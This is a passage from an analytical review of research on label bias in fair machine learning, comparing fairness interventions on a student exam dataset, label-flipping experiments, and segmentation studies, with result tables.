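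Defrance and colleagues present these results as curves, which show the direction better than the size. To give a sense of the size, the table uses the counts in Lenders's version of the data to score three simple rules against each set of labels.

| Rule | Accuracy on biased labels | Accuracy on exam results | Girls' pass rate minus boys' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the biased labels | 100% | 78.6% | 17.8 points |
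| Pass everyone | 66.8% | 82.6% | 0 points |
| Predict every exam result correctly | 78.6% | 100% | 3.5 points |

Measured against the biased labels, passing every student is 33 points less accurate than repeating those labels, but measured against the exam results, it is 4 points more accurate. This reversal exposes a weakness of the dataset. Because 83% of the students passed, almost any method that passes more of them will gain accuracy on the exam results. Part of the gain that Defrance and colleagues found may come from this rather than from identifying the boys whom the volunteers underrated.

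Lenders's own tests were less favourable to fairness methods. One method, massaging, changes some training labels to even out the groups' pass rates. Another, exponentiated gradient reduction, retrains a classifier with different weights until it meets a fairness criterion. Both looked effective when tested against the biased labels. When tested against the exam results, they narrowed the gap between boys and girls but were less accurate than a classifier with no intervention. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because equal pass rates don't ensure that the right students pass.

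The general reason, according to Favier and colleagues, is that a method can undo label bias only by changing the labels that are wrong, and evening out the rates may change others instead. Massaging uses a model trained on the biased data to choose whom to relabel. That works if the model ranks people correctly within each group, as it does when errors are random. In this test, the volunteers marked down students with little study time, so the model's ranking was probably wrong too.

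Exponentiated gradient reduction was also among the ten methods in *ABCFair*, so the two studies partly conflict. They used different classifiers, and Defrance and colleagues considered parents' education as well as sex. The dataset also has only 856 students, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Lenders's plotted accuracies are roughly between 70% and 80%, so passing everyone would have beaten most of the methods. I would not rank fairness methods on this evidence, but both studies found that biased labels can make a poor method look good.

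This pattern also appears in a third study, *ProbLog4Fairness*, which used the same students and assumed that the error rates were known. Its method had a higher F1 score on the exam results than massaging or a method that adjusts predictions after training. On the biased labels, those two methods wrongly appeared better. A simplified version that ignored fails recorded as passes did better still, perhaps because only 149 students failed the exam, too few to estimate that error rate well.

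### How the damage grows with the flip rate

Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers without any fairness constraint, so their study shows how much harm label bias does, but not whether a constraint repairs it. In some runs they flipped some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels, and in others they removed some or all of the group. The table gives the difference in true positive rates between the groups, measured on the original labels. The last column shows how well the features reveal a person's group, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfectly).

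| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | No change | 20% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Group removed | Features reveal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (women) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Community crime rates (non-White) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| German credit (25 or younger) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
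| COMPAS (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Census employment (non-White) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.68 |

In the census income data, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. In the last two rows, even flipping every positive label hardly changed the gap.

Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. Their classifiers aren't given a person's group, so they can treat the groups differently only if other features reveal it. When those features reveal little, the classifier lowers its predictions for everyone instead of for the disadvantaged group alone. In the employment data, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell too. A small gap can therefore mean that both groups are being wrongly rejected. I would also be careful with the finding that removing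 revealing features weakens the effect of flipped labels on the gap. Removing them may spread the harm instead of reducing it, much as equal opportunity raised A's cut in the example with continuous scores.

### Fairness penalties in image segmentation

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* tests remedies as well as measurement. Its models learn from biased outlines of objects in pictures and are then scored against better outlines. The score is the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, as a percentage of the total area they cover together.

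The datasets differ in how realistic the label errors are. For the face photographs, the researchers shrank half of the women's outlines. For the microscope images of cells, they used two real drawing styles, one tight and one loose, and gave the loose outlines to an artificially tinted group. For the skin lesion photographs, they used outlines by several annotators and assigned looser ones to half of the images of darker skin. Each table entry gives the average score, followed by the gap between groups in points.

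| Training | Faces | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 / 5.5 | 91.2 / 4.4 | 81.7 / 19.6 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 93.0 / 5.7 | 91.9 / 3.6 | 79.8 / 13.9 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 93.0 / 5.6 | 92.0 / 3.4 | 79.6 / 13.6 |
| Reference-group method | 96.8 / 0.5 | 91.8 / 3.6 | 85.8 / 6.7 |

The fairness penalties made no useful difference on the faces and helped slightly on the cells. On the skin images, they narrowed the gap by about 6 points but lowered the average score by about 2. These results are evidence against the idea that a fairness constraint generally repairs biased labels, although the tests involved outlining objects, which is a different task from accepting or rejecting people.

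The researchers' own method, in the last row, learns how outlines differ between groups and then draws every outline in the style of a reference group. It did much better on the faces and skin images, but it depends on knowing which group has the better outlines. If every group's outlines are biased, the method will reproduce the bias.

When the researchers enlarged half of the disadvantaged group's outlines instead of shrinking them, the measured gap was 8.3 points but the true gap was only 1.7. A developer who relied on the measured gap could have overcorrected.

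### Injected errors and real ones

Most of this evidence comes from label errors that researchers added themselves. Wick and colleagues generated theirs, Ceccon and colleagues flipped labels at random within a group, and the segmentation study altered the outlines of faces. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) tests its method on images with label bias set to 0.2 and 0.4. The datasets are also familiar. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that most studies test fairness methods on one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, the census income data or German credit.

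Experiments with injected errors are useful for comparing remedies because the researcher knows the correct labels. In *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021), two fairness methods had smaller fairness violations than two methods designed for noisy labels, but lower F1 scores. As label bias increased, the fairness methods became less accurate and less fair, while the noisy-label methods changed less. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that adjusting predictions after training worked as long as the label had no measurement bias. It also found that mismeasurement and real historical disadvantage produce similar patterns in the data but need different remedies.

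However, these experiments, like the earlier ones with credit scores and income data, can't show what errors real datasets contain. If a researcher flips labels at random, the experiment also builds in the theory's main assumption, so it can't test that assumption.

The few studies of real errors suggest that the random-flip assumption is too simple. The volunteers' mistakes about students depended on study habits as well as sex. *ProbLog4Fairness* also used celebrity photographs for which other researchers had corrected the label "mouth slightly open". Training on the corrected labels raised the F1 score by about 10%. The labelling errors were related to smiling, blurry pictures and high cheekbones. Correcting for all three regained more of the lost performance than correcting for any one.

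These real errors came from volunteers, not from a lender, an employer or a court. The volunteers had no stake in their predictions, and some had just seen material meant to bias them. The exam results are also an imperfect standard, since some students may have had better help preparing. Most importantly, every student sat the exam, whatever the volunteers predicted, so *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, which introduced the full dataset, could compare each prediction with an outcome. A bank could use the same design only if it also lent to some applicants it would normally refuse.
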